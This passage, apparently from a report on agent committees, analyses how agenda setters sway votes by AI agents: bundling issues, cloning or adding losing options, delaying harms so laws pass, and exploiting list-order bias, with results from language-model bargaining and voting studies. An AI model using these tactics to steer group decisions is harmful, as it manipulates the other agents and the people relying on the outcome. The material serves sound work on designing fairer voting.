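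In the first round, the setter proposes Y against Z. The agents can see that accepting Y leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Agents 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote yes, and two rounds later the setter gets W, its favourite.

Agent 1 has voted to replace its favourite option, Z, with its least favourite. This is rational because agents 2 and 3 would otherwise replace Z with Y in the last round. Foresight doesn't protect the voters because none of them can rely on the others to keep rejecting proposals. The same three proposals would pass if each agent considered only the current vote, since Y beats Z, X beats Y and W beats X.

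The setter would do worse if it had to announce a fixed agenda at the start. If voters look ahead, it could then get X at best, by scheduling X first and Y second.

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. It holds when, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. They prove that with a fixed list of n options and at least n − 1 rounds, the setter gets its favourite from every possible fallback if and only if this condition holds.

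The condition often fails for short lists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the condition holds only when that option is also the setter's favourite. In the nine-agent committee, "test first" beats both alternatives. If the setter wants to deploy and the fallback is "hand to a person", the best it can get is "test first". But if the fallback is "deploy", the setter can propose nothing, and the software ships even though a majority prefers either alternative to deploying. A Condorcet winner is therefore protected from a bad order of votes only if it is on the ballot.

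The condition also fails when the options lie along a single scale. In the update example, once 80 is the fallback, no majority will accept anything higher, so the setter gains nothing from extra rounds. With two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals. With three or more, it almost always holds, even if the voters nearly agree and the setter wants something far away. When it holds, the setter can get as close as it likes to its ideal, given enough rounds. The setter therefore benefits from bundling decisions, and may gain by adding an issue that is already settled the way it wants. A coordinating agent that puts the size of a release, the length of the trial and the testing budget into one package has more power than one that must propose each separately.

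If the setter can shift benefits from one agent to another, as when a committee divides a budget, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. In general, with *n* voters and *q* votes needed to pass a proposal, the setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. In a committee of nine, that means three rounds if a proposal needs five votes, five if it needs seven, and nine if it needs eight. The formula doesn't apply if a proposal needs all nine votes, because every voter then has a veto. The setter can then choose only among outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the fallback. In the four-option example, Z would stand, because agent 1 likes nothing better.

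The setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues point to earlier work in which the possibility of endless revision severely limits the setter's power. They conclude that a setter may want to invent a deadline if none exists. Software for agent committees often has one. *RoundTable*, for example, ran for ten rounds, although every agent could make proposals.

### Random and rotating proposers

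An obvious remedy is to choose the proposing agent at random. With a single vote, this only changes who has the power, but with two or more votes it can also change the proposers' incentives.

On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose a large group of voters has a median ideal of 40 and the fallback starts at 0. If the fallback is still 0 in the last round, a proposer that wants 100 will get 80, and one that wants 10 will get 10. The proposer in the round before doesn't know which of these proposers will come next. It can remove the risk by proposing 40, because no later proposal can beat 40.

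Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, prove that most early proposers will propose the median voter's ideal, whatever their own ideals. In the example, even a proposer that wants 100 would offer 40 in the first of two rounds, as long as the voters' ideals aren't spread too unevenly around the median. Proposers propose their own ideals instead only when the group is unevenly spread and both they and the fallback are at the same extreme end of it. Even then, under the paper's assumptions, the chance of ending at the median is above 96.8 percent after six rounds. The last proposer still behaves like Romer and Rosenthal's setter, but by then the fallback is usually at the median, so the proposer can't move the outcome closer to its own ideal.

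The proof assumes a single scale, a publicly known spread of ideals, and so many voters that no single one matters. Gersbach and Valkanova expect a similar result to hold approximately in large but finite groups, but a committee of three or five agents is much smaller.

Taking turns as proposer works much less well when the agents are dividing something up. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which the proposer changes but one proposer still gets nearly everything. In one, about public projects that benefit particular districts, the last proposer is effectively a dictator. In another, where accepting an offer ends the bargaining, the first proposer takes the whole amount if the agents can partly predict who will have bargaining power later. A designer who rotates the proposer in a fixed, published order may therefore still be choosing the winner, though less obviously.

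### One final offer among language models

All of these results assume a setter that makes good use of its position. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (November 2026), Fuad Ali tested whether language models do. Three groups each had a representative, and one model played all of them through separate calls, with instructions to earn as much as possible for the group in question. One of the three chose the final offer, and then they all voted. If the offer failed, every group got its fallback payoff.

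The opening case had these payoffs, and the offer needed all three votes.

| | P1 (requested) | P2 (offered) | P3 (fallback) | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's group | 51 | 77 | 41 | 57 |
| Requesting party's group | 58 | 33 | 42 | 47 |
| Third group | 60 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| Groups that gain | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Before the offer, the second representative publicly asked for P1, which would have made everyone better off. The proposer offered P2 instead. The second representative voted no because its group would have lost nine points under P2, and everyone got the fallback.

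A skilled setter would have offered P4. That plan also beats the fallback for all three groups, and it gives the proposer's group 57 points, the most it could get with everyone's agreement. The proposer overreached, and its group got 41 points. Someone who read only the voting record would conclude that the second representative had blocked a deal, when it had asked for one that all three had reason to accept.

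The main experiment repeated this situation in 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight Chinese model. As in the table, every menu contained a plan that was best for the proposer but hurt the requesting party, two compromises that helped everyone, and the fallback. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request, and a reminder that the offer needed three votes. One copy also saw the last row of the table, which counts the groups that gain under each plan. The voters never saw these counts.

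| Result under unanimity | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offered the requested compromise, and it passed | 4 | 17 |
| Proposer offered the other compromise, and it passed | 2 | 14 |
| Proposer offered a plan that hurt the requesting party, which vetoed it | 54 | 29 |

Agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 in 60 to 31 in 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points with a conservative 95 percent interval of 18.8 to 58.5. The proposer could have worked out the counts from the payoffs.

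The voting was nearly flawless. All 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it. In all 60 games, that party had also asked for a plan that helped everyone. So the failures came from the choice of offer, the one step the other two representatives didn't control.

Even with the counts, the proposers were poor agenda setters by Romer and Rosenthal's standard. They chose the compromise that was better for their own group in only 14 of the 60 games. They may have done no strategic reasoning and just picked a plan marked with a three.

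An earlier experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and menus of eight plans to compare voting rules. In 12 of its 18 games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan helped everyone. Fuad Ali ran each of these games twice under each rule, once showing the proposer only which plans the others had nominated and once also showing their messages.

| Result in the conflict games | Majority rule | Unanimity |
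|---|---|---|
| Final offers | 24 | 24 |
| Offers that passed | 15 | 2 |
| Passed offers that hurt one group | 15 | 0 |
| Passed offers that helped everyone | 0 | 2 |

Under majority rule, two groups repeatedly gained at the expense of the third. Requiring all three votes would have blocked all 15 of those deals. But unanimity rarely produced a better deal, and it left the groups with the fallback in 22 of 24 cases. The other two representatives share some of the responsibility. They could make counteroffers before the final proposal, but under unanimity they never nominated the plan that helped everyone. In the six games where the groups' interests aligned, the best plan passed every time under both rules.

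These numbers don't measure what agent committees do in general, because each experiment used a single model in all three roles, with known payoffs, a short menu and one final offer. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be much better at finding the offer that will pass. Fuad Ali also points out that a proposer picking one of the four plans at random would have offered a mutual gain half the time. The proposers with counts did so 31 times in 60, hardly better than chance, and those without counts did far worse. The counts therefore corrected the proposers' habit of offering the plan that was best for themselves regardless of whether it could pass, but there is little sign that they produced skilled bargaining.

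### When the agents write the proposals and vote them down

In the bargaining games, good plans failed because only one agent could put them to a vote. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave every agent that power and found a different obstacle. Five agents share a simulated fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings drops out for good. Each round, any agent can propose one law, written as a short program. Software tests the law on a copy of the game and shows the voters a summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force.

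In the harshest version of the game, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents, so the group needs savings or fewer members. Across three versions of the game, the agents made 2,171 proposals, and 16.9 percent would have removed at least one agent that the preview named. Only catch limits and welfare laws were proposed more often. But the agents passed 1.6 percent of the removal laws, compared with 35.4 percent of the catch limits, and Rehm concludes that ratification was the bottleneck.

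The committee might still have done badly without a vote. In the harshest version, only 2.5 percent of runs lasted all twelve rounds without any agent starving. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone, every removal law took effect, but the figure rose only to 15 percent. With 40 runs in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. The lone ruler also enacted fewer laws, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Two other changes each raised the figure to 27.5 percent: letting the agents reason at length before proposing and voting, and giving the group a starting reserve of 100 units that it could share out by law. In ten of the eleven successful runs with the reserve, all five agents survived.

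The voters also may not have been wrong to say no. Rehm's measure counts a run as a success if nobody starved, even if the group expelled some of its members. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 removal laws that named the agents to be removed would have removed two or more at once, although a full lake could feed four of the five agents. The agents facing removal voted for these laws 6 percent of the time, and the others only 18 percent.

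Whether voters rejected a law also depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. Rehm took one law from a game that would remove a player and varied when the removal would happen. If the removal was immediate, the preview named the victim and 8.3 percent of votes were in favour. If it came in a later round, the preview showed no removal and 54.7 percent were in favour. About two thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so most had noticed it. Showing voters the full program instead of the summary lowered support to 4.2 percent for the immediate version and 35.4 percent for the delayed one. A proposer could therefore make a harmful law more likely to pass by delaying the harm.

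### What a veto protects and what it can't obtain

A veto guarantees its holder at least the fallback. In Fuad Ali's opening case, it kept the requesting party's group at 42 points instead of 33. The worse the fallback is for the holder, the less the veto protects it. The median agent in the update example could also have voted no, but the update would then have gone to nobody, which the agent liked no better than the proposed 80 percent.

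To use a veto well, an agent also has to know how a proposal would affect it. This was easy for the voters in the bargaining games, who saw their own payoffs beside the fallback. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) analyse a proposer that knows more than the veto holder. In their example, the proposer picks one of eight plans, and there is a one in four chance that the veto holder can evaluate it. In equilibrium, the proposer offers a plan that benefits both sides about 84 percent of the time. But a veto holder that can't evaluate the plan accepts only 17 percent of the time, because it suspects that the plan helps only the proposer. Overall, about a third of the proposals pass.

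Both sides would do better if a program picked the plan at random, because the responder could accept without worrying about why it was seeing that plan. With the fallback worth 0, the proposer's expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03. Up to a point, both sides also gain when the responder is more likely to understand the proposal. For an agent committee, this is a reason to give the voters the same information as the proposer, even if the proposer is usually honest.

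The requesting party could veto P2 as often as it liked, but only the proposer could put its request for 58 points to a vote. With a record of the requests, an overseer could at least see what the group had missed. A stronger remedy is to give the other agents some control over the ballot, for instance by requiring a vote on any plan that one of them requests. In all 60 Qwen games, this rule would have led to a vote on a plan that helped everyone. Fuad Ali didn't test the rule, and representatives might ask for more if they knew that their requests would force a vote.

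## Can adding or removing an option change which of the others wins?

Putting every requested plan to a vote adds options to the ballot, and a new option can change which of the old ones wins even if it loses. The voting rule may produce a different winner although the agents still rank the old options the same way, or the agents may rank the old options differently once they see the new one. A better voting rule can prevent much of the first kind of change, but it can't correct rankings that have shifted.

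### The same rankings with different ballots

In the nine-agent committee, four agents rank "deploy" top, "test first" second and "hand to a person" last. Three have the reverse ranking, and two rank "test first" top, "hand to a person" second and "deploy" last. Under plurality, the winner depends on which options the designer lists.

| Options on the ballot | First places | Winner |
|---|---|---|
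| All three | deploy 4, hand to a person 3, test first 2 | deploy |
| Without "hand to a person" | test first 5, deploy 4 | test first |
| Without "test first" | hand to a person 5, deploy 4 | hand to a person |
| All three, with "deploy" in two versions | hand to a person 3, test first 2, deploy now 2, deploy tonight 2 | hand to a person |

In the last row, the four agents that favour deployment split evenly between two versions of it. "Hand to a person" then wins with three votes, although six of the nine agents prefer testing first to handing over. A setter who controls only the list can therefore get any of the three outcomes without changing any agent's preferences.

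The same thing happens in human elections. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 1934 race for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. If only one of the two Republicans had run, the Democrat would probably have lost.

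### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Plurality lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ordering of two options to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. For a committee that picks a single winner, this means removing a losing option must not change the result.

No rule that follows the majority when two options remain can guarantee that removing a losing option leaves the winner unchanged. Suppose the votes form a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the rule elects A, removing B makes C the winner, because a majority prefers C to A. The same problem arises if the rule elects B or C.

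The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1950. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible profile into a group ranking can satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one voter a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover how often a rule will fail, which varies a great deal between rules. If a committee has a Condorcet winner and its rule always elects one, removing losers doesn't change the result, because the winner still beats every remaining option. The nine agents would choose "test first" under such a rule whichever loser the setter removed.

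Removing a losing option can still change the winner under a rule that uses the full rankings. Instant runoff, which several countries use in elections, repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. In the nine-agent committee, it eliminates "test first" and then elects "hand to a person" over "deploy", 5–4. If the setter removes "deploy", which lost, "test first" beats "hand to a person" 6–3.

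### Clones and strategic nomination

Independence of clones is an easier condition to meet. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other. The condition requires that adding or removing a clone doesn't change whether one of the clones wins or whether any given option outside the group wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced it in 1987. Berker and colleagues report that he once won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

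The definition depends only on rankings, so clones can be quite different actions. "Test first" and "hand to a person" are clones in the nine-agent committee because no agent ranks "deploy" between them. This explains the first three rows of the table. Five agents oppose deployment, and they lose under plurality only because they split their votes between these two options. Any rule that meets the condition would have to elect one of the two.

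Plurality fails the condition, and so does the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Berker and colleagues list instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method among the rules that pass, though Ranked Pairs needs a particular way of breaking ties. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method both use head-to-head results. Ranked Pairs accepts these results from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Schulze's method compares two options through chains of head-to-head wins, and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win.

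Cloning an option tends to hurt it under plurality, but can help it under the Borda count. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, and "test first" wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. If someone adds a slightly worse version of "deploy", which every agent ranks just below the original, a first place earns three points and "deploy" beats "test first" by 17 points to 16. The four agents that favour deployment rank the copy between "deploy" and "test first", so each of them adds a point to the lead of "deploy" over "test first". The other five rank the copy last, which gives both options an extra point and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

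This also matters outside committees, because a common method of training language models works much like a Borda count. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, which scores new answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that the standard method orders answers by their average rate of winning against the others, so near-duplicates can change the scores. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions of romance highest on the original data, but descriptions of art highest after they added near-copies. When they gave less weight to answers that closely resembled others, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores. The experiment used one prompt and simulated readers, so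 it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Language models make it easy to clone an option. Berker and colleagues point out that when the options are drafts of a text, anyone can introduce a near-duplicate of an existing draft. Adding or withdrawing options to change the result is called strategic nomination, and an agent allowed to write its own proposals can do it by rewording an existing one.

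Even a rule that passes the clone test may pick the wrong clone. Instant runoff elects "hand to a person" from the nine-agent profile, although six agents prefer "test first". Berker and colleagues describe a procedure that corrects this for any rule that treats all the options alike. The committee first chooses between groups of clones and then chooses within the winning group. Here, it would vote 5–4 against deployment and then 6–3 for testing. However, the modified rule can lose other good properties, such as the guarantee that a voter never hurts an option's chances by ranking it higher.

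A program that merges similar options before a vote carries out only half of this procedure, and it usually has to judge similarity from the options' wording. Two plans that read almost alike may differ in the one detail that matters to the agents. Judging similarity from the agents' rankings is safer, but the program can collect those only once the options are on a ballot.

### Near-clones in real votes

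Real options are rarely perfect clones, and a single voter who ranks another option between two near-clones can be enough to break the guarantee. Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that with four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method are not reliably independent of near-clones, however few voters separate them. Removing either of two near-clones can even change the winner when neither of them was winning.

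Delemazure also measured how often perfect clones occur in data that resemble an agent committee's ballots. In an experiment on AI-assisted deliberation, groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's own opinions. Of the 2,581 resulting sets of rankings, 36.5 percent contained perfect clones, compared with 17.3 percent of random sets of the same size.

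| Share of cases where the outcome held | Plurality | Borda count | Instant runoff | Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing either of two perfect clones | 91 percent | 91 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Removing either of two near-clones | 73 percent | 71 percent | 85 percent | 83 percent |
| Removing any one loser | 74 percent | 78 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |

The near-clones are pairs that all but one of the five people ranked next to each other. The last row counts profiles in which no single loser's removal would have changed the outcome. Under plurality, about a quarter of these small groups had at least one losing statement whose removal would have changed the result. Under Ranked Pairs, one in twenty did. Delemazure counts all tied options as winners, so some of these changes may only make or break a tie, which happens easily with five voters. The voters were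 people, but the options came from a language model, which may be why so many were clones.

### Choosing which options to add or delete

Computer scientists study this kind of interference as control by adding or deleting candidates. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) define the problems formally in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*. In the adding version, the setter has a favourite and knows the options on the ballot, the spare options, and how every voter ranks them all. The question is whether adding at most *k* of the spares can make the favourite win. In the deleting version, the setter may remove at most *k* options other than the favourite. Each problem also has a destructive form, in which the setter only wants to stop a particular option from winning.

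Adding an option can give the setter the winner it wants even when deleting one can't. The nine agents have a Condorcet winner, so under Ranked Pairs the setter can't make "deploy" win by deleting a single rival. Suppose the setter instead adds a "supervised release", in which the software ships while a person watches it, and the agents fit it into their rankings like this.

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
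|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | deploy | supervised release | test first | hand to a person |
| 3 | supervised release | hand to a person | test first | deploy |
| 2 | test first | hand to a person | deploy | supervised release |

No agent has changed its ranking of the original three options. The new option, "supervised release", beats "test first" and "hand to a person" by 7–2 each and loses to "deploy" 6–3. Ranked Pairs accepts these results first, then skips the 5–4 win of "test first" over "deploy" because accepting it would complete a cycle. Under both Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, adding the losing option changes the winner from "test first", the original majority's choice, to "deploy".

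Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, classify voting rules by how they respond to each kind of interference, or "control". A rule is immune if the interference can never work. It is vulnerable if the interference can work and a fast algorithm can always determine whether it will. It is resistant if the interference can work but determining whether it will is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

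Computational resistance gives an agent committee very little protection. The difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and committees tend to have short ballots. With ten spare options there are 1,024 possible sets of additions, and a program can test them all almost instantly. NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases, so typical ones may be easy. Nor does it prevent accidents, since a designer who adds an option in good faith can still change the winner. To manipulate the result deliberately, the setter needs the agents' rankings, including their rankings of the spare options. Keeping those private is likely to be a better defence than choosing a rule that makes manipulation hard to compute.

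Approval voting, in which the option that the most agents accept wins, is immune to attempts to make an option win by adding others. A new option can win, but it can't take approvals away from the old ones. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this immunity, because it applies to rules that use only rankings.

The immunity can disappear if the setter has a second tool. In an example from Faliszewski and colleagues, the setter's favourite has 50 approvals and its rival has 100. The setter adds a third option, also with 100 approvals, and then splits the ballot into two preliminary votes. The favourite stands alone in the first, and the two stronger options tie in the second. Under the rule used, all tied options are eliminated, so the favourite wins.

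### When a new option changes the agent's judgement

Approval voting's immunity also assumes that an agent would approve the same options whatever else is on the list. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, a model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and fixed their materials and analysis before taking any measurements, then made almost 300,000 calls to the model.

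For an individual chooser, independence means that adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. If Jev considers A twice as likely as B, it should still do so after someone adds C, even if both probabilities fall.

The texts were mostly customer requests, such as questions to a bank, and Jev had to pick the right category for each. The researchers first offered only the correct label and the wrong label that Jev had given the highest probability. They then added a third label, which was one of five kinds: an unrelated topic, a random category, a label similar to the correct one, a label similar to the wrong one, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. They tried every order of the labels. Because Jev's answers vary slightly from run to run, they also repeated the calls and subtracted that variation from the results.

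Every kind of addition changed the odds between the original two labels, even an unrelated topic that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. On texts where both labels were serious contenders, the log odds typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2 to 1.7. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 70 percent to about 63 or 76 percent, depending on its direction.

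Some shifts had a clear direction. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10 percent. Adding a label similar to the correct answer had no detectable effect when the new label came last in the list. Similar labels caused larger shifts when they came first.

The paraphrase acted as a clone. As under plurality, it drew mainly on the original wording's share and took almost nothing from the correct label, which fell only from 66 to 64 percent. If Jev had scored each label separately and then scaled the scores to add up to 100 percent, the correct label would have fallen to about 49 percent. If Jev had treated the two wordings as one option, the correct label would have kept its share and the wordings would have split the rest equally, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the rest.

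How often the first choice changes matters most for a vote. On the banking requests, it changed in 5 to 6 percent of cases after an ordinary addition and 15 percent after a paraphrase, compared with 1 percent when the researchers repeated the call unchanged. Among close cases, the rates were 14 to 16 percent after an ordinary addition and 31 percent after a paraphrase. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an extra label removed about as many errors as it introduced. But a single changed vote can still reverse a 5–4 decision. If each of nine agents independently changed its first choice 5 percent of the time, at least one would do so in 37 percent of decisions. Copies of one model would be less independent and could all change together.

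Longer lists made the shifts larger. When off-topic labels brought the list to 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by almost 3, and accuracy fell from 85 to 81 percent. Asking Jev up to 128 other questions in the same call made no measurable difference.

Jev is a single classification model, and the study involved no voting. Ordinary language-model agents may be more sensitive to an added option. For comparison, Rajput and colleagues listed the options in a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open-weight language model, and measured the probability it gave each option's name. Adding one option typically multiplied or divided the odds by 2 to 3. This setup is closer to a committee's, because agents in a committee also read their options from a prompt. But the model is tiny by current standards and did little better than guessing on the close cases, so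 its results may be weak evidence about the models that companies deploy.

The researchers also tried to fix this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The shifts almost vanished, with none larger than 0.02. However, choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69 percent with separate questions and 85 percent with the whole list. Comparing options seems to help the model choose between them, but it also lets an irrelevant option interfere.

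For a committee, separate yes-or-no questions amount to an approval vote in which no agent sees the full list. This would address both problems, because neither the agents' answers about an option nor its approval count would depend on the other options. Whether that justifies losing nine points of accuracy depends on how much the designer distrusts whoever writes the list. A committee could also use both methods and look more closely at any decision where their results differ.

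### How a ballot narrows when agents write it

Habermolt, a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users, gives some evidence about what happens when agents write the options themselves. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HABERMOLT*. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and writes an opinion for each debate it joins. Any agent may then propose a statement for the whole group, and all the agents rank the statements. Schulze's method picks the winner, so adding an exact duplicate of a statement shouldn't affect the result.

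The builders expected agent-written options to be a weakness, since an agent may write a statement more to win than to represent its user. They compared the site's winning statements from ten debates with statements from other methods. For each agent, a judge model decided whether the method's statement represented that agent's user better than a baseline statement, which one model had written directly from all the opinions. They ran the comparison with two different judge models.

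| Where the options came from | Preferred to the baseline (GPT-5.4 mini as judge) | Preferred to the baseline (Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote them on the live site | 62 percent | 93 percent |
| One model wrote 15 contrasting statements | 24 percent | 36 percent |
| Each agent wrote from its own user's opinion | 20 percent | 37 percent |

In all three rows, agents ranked the options. The second and third rows used a different counting rule from the live site, but applying that rule to the site's rankings gave 57 and 88 percent, so the difference in rules doesn't explain the gap. The live site's statements had also developed over weeks, while the others came from a single round.

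Low and colleagues conclude that letting the same agents write and rank the options wasn't the handicap they had feared. But the third row makes it doubtful that authorship explains the result, because agents also wrote those statements, which did about as badly as the ones from a single model. The two weaker methods both deliberately produced varied options, whereas the live site shows each agent all the opinions and asks it for common ground.

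That instruction helps explain what the builders call "statement-pool collapse", in which the proposals on the site became too similar. Many agents had read the same opinions and followed the same instruction, and they wrote similar proposals, which narrowed the ballot even though nobody had tried to restrict it. When the builders told agents to start from their own user's view instead, the pool was two to three times as diverse.

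The opinions were already alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in content, the average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 when agents wrote without consulting their users and 0.649 when they had interviewed their users about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another, so mixing models may not be enough to give a ballot more varied options.

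This also affects how to read the live site's high scores. The judges decided what represented a user from the agent's notes and opinion. If the opinions have drifted towards a model's default view, a statement of that default will seem to represent everyone. The winning statements were also vague. When the two judges rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, their averages were 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, compare the process to a popularity contest that produces bland statements nobody objects to.

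A clone-proof rule can't help when options are missing from the ballot, because it only protects the group from having too many copies of an option. A new statement also starts at a disadvantage, because the site places it in the middle of each agent's ranking, below the statements the agent already ranks highly, until the agent reconsiders. Users could widen the ballot themselves, since they can edit their agents' opinions, rankings and statements at any time, but only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the site had ever revised one.

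## Does the order in which options are listed sway the agents?

After a program chooses the options for a ballot, it has to list them in some order. This differs from the order of successive votes because the agents see the whole list at once. An agent that judged the options only by their content would choose the same one wherever it appeared, but some language models show position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list.

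Researchers measure the effect of order by giving a model the same options in different orders and counting how often its answer changes, or how often it picks each place in the list. With ten options in random order, an unbiased model should pick each place about a tenth of the time. A careful test also separates an option's place from its label, because a model may favour the letter A or the number 1 wherever it appears.

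### How a committee can amplify a small bias

Suppose nine agents are indifferent between two options, and each independently picks the first-listed one with probability 0.6. The chance that exactly *k* of them pick it is C(9, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of nine. Adding this up for every majority, from *k* = 5 to 9, gives 0.73, so the committee chooses the first-listed option 73 percent of the time, although each member does so only 60 percent of the time. A larger committee amplifies the bias further.

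| Number of agents | Majority picks the first option, if each agent does so 55 percent of the time | Majority picks the first option, if each agent does so 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 percent | 65 percent |
| 9 | 62 percent | 73 percent |
| 25 | 69 percent | 85 percent |
| 101 | 84 percent | 98 percent |

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters share. This is the usual reason for having a committee, because the vote strengthens a shared tendency towards the right answer, but it also strengthens a shared tendency to pick the option at the top of the list.

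The calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, but copies of one model may not. If the nine copies always agree and pick the first option on 60 percent of such questions, the committee also picks it 60 percent of the time, so voting does not amplify the bias.

Listing order also has less effect when agents have clear preferences. If four agents firmly favour each option and only the ninth is indifferent, the first-listed option wins 60 percent of the time.

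### Shuffling the list for each agent

The simplest remedy is to toss a coin for each agent to decide which option it sees first. An agent in the example then votes for option A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so neither option has an advantage. The order still biases each agent as much as before, but it now favors option A for some agents and option B for others.

Giving every agent the same order doesn't have this effect, even if the program picks that order at random. A single coin toss for the whole committee stops a setter from deciding which option benefits. But the outcome still depends heavily on the toss, because whichever option is listed first wins 73 percent of the time.

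A program can also balance the orders deliberately. With nine agents, five could see A first and four could see B first, which gives A a 53 percent chance of winning. For longer lists, researchers use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each option appears in each position equally often.

Shuffling the options is harder when the agents discuss them before voting, because "option 2" has to mean the same thing to every agent. The program can give each option a fixed name and shuffle only the order in which the options are listed, but the names may then sway the agents.

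Some designers assume that the order of the options doesn't affect the models' answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) do so in *Beyond Majority Voting*, which proposes a way to combine several models' answers. They argue that models now handle long texts well enough not to favour earlier options. Their method shuffles the labels for each question so that every label is equally likely to be the correct one, but if all the models saw the same shuffled list, a shared position bias would still push them towards the same wrong answer. That would also break their assumption that the models' errors are independent, although they extend their theory to cases where this assumption fails.

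### An early test with 180 voters

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) tested order effects on an electorate of 180 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo in one set of runs and LLaMA-2 70B in another. The agents voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on city projects in Zurich, each choosing five of 24 projects. They voted with the original list, with the list reversed, and with the original order but reversed ID numbers.

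Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings of the projects are. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the list was reversed, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a τ of −0.2 with its old one, so the two agreed less than random rankings would on average. Reversing the list changed GPT-4's ranking less, but changing only the ID numbers altered it noticeably and moved some of the least popular projects up.

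Yang and colleagues found that the order of the list affected the vote totals, but they found no primacy effect, a general preference for items near the top. A project's position didn't predict how well it did. An agenda setter therefore couldn't reliably help its favourite by listing it first, but it could try several orders on copies of the agents and use the one that gave the result it wanted. Reading the agents' explanations wouldn't have revealed this, because each agent gave convincing reasons for its vote and the effect of the order showed up only in the totals.

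### Short lists and newer models

Both of those models are now very old. Newer ones barely react to order when the list is short and the answer is clear. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated lists of three or five options for gemma4-31b, a mid-sized open-weight model, and the model changed its answer on 0 to 2.4 percent of items, depending on the task. It was right at least 96 percent of the time, so there was little room for the order to matter. By contrast, Laya, a specialised classification model, changed its answer on 31.7 percent of items in one of the same tasks.

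*PerSo* (2026), a study of social intelligence, found larger biases on a question that calls for more judgement. Fifteen models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve of them picked the first persuader between 45 and 58 percent of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the second 60 to 65.5 percent of the time. The 0.6 probability in the nine-agent example is therefore realistic for some recent models but high for most. With these three models, a setter would do better to list its favourite last.

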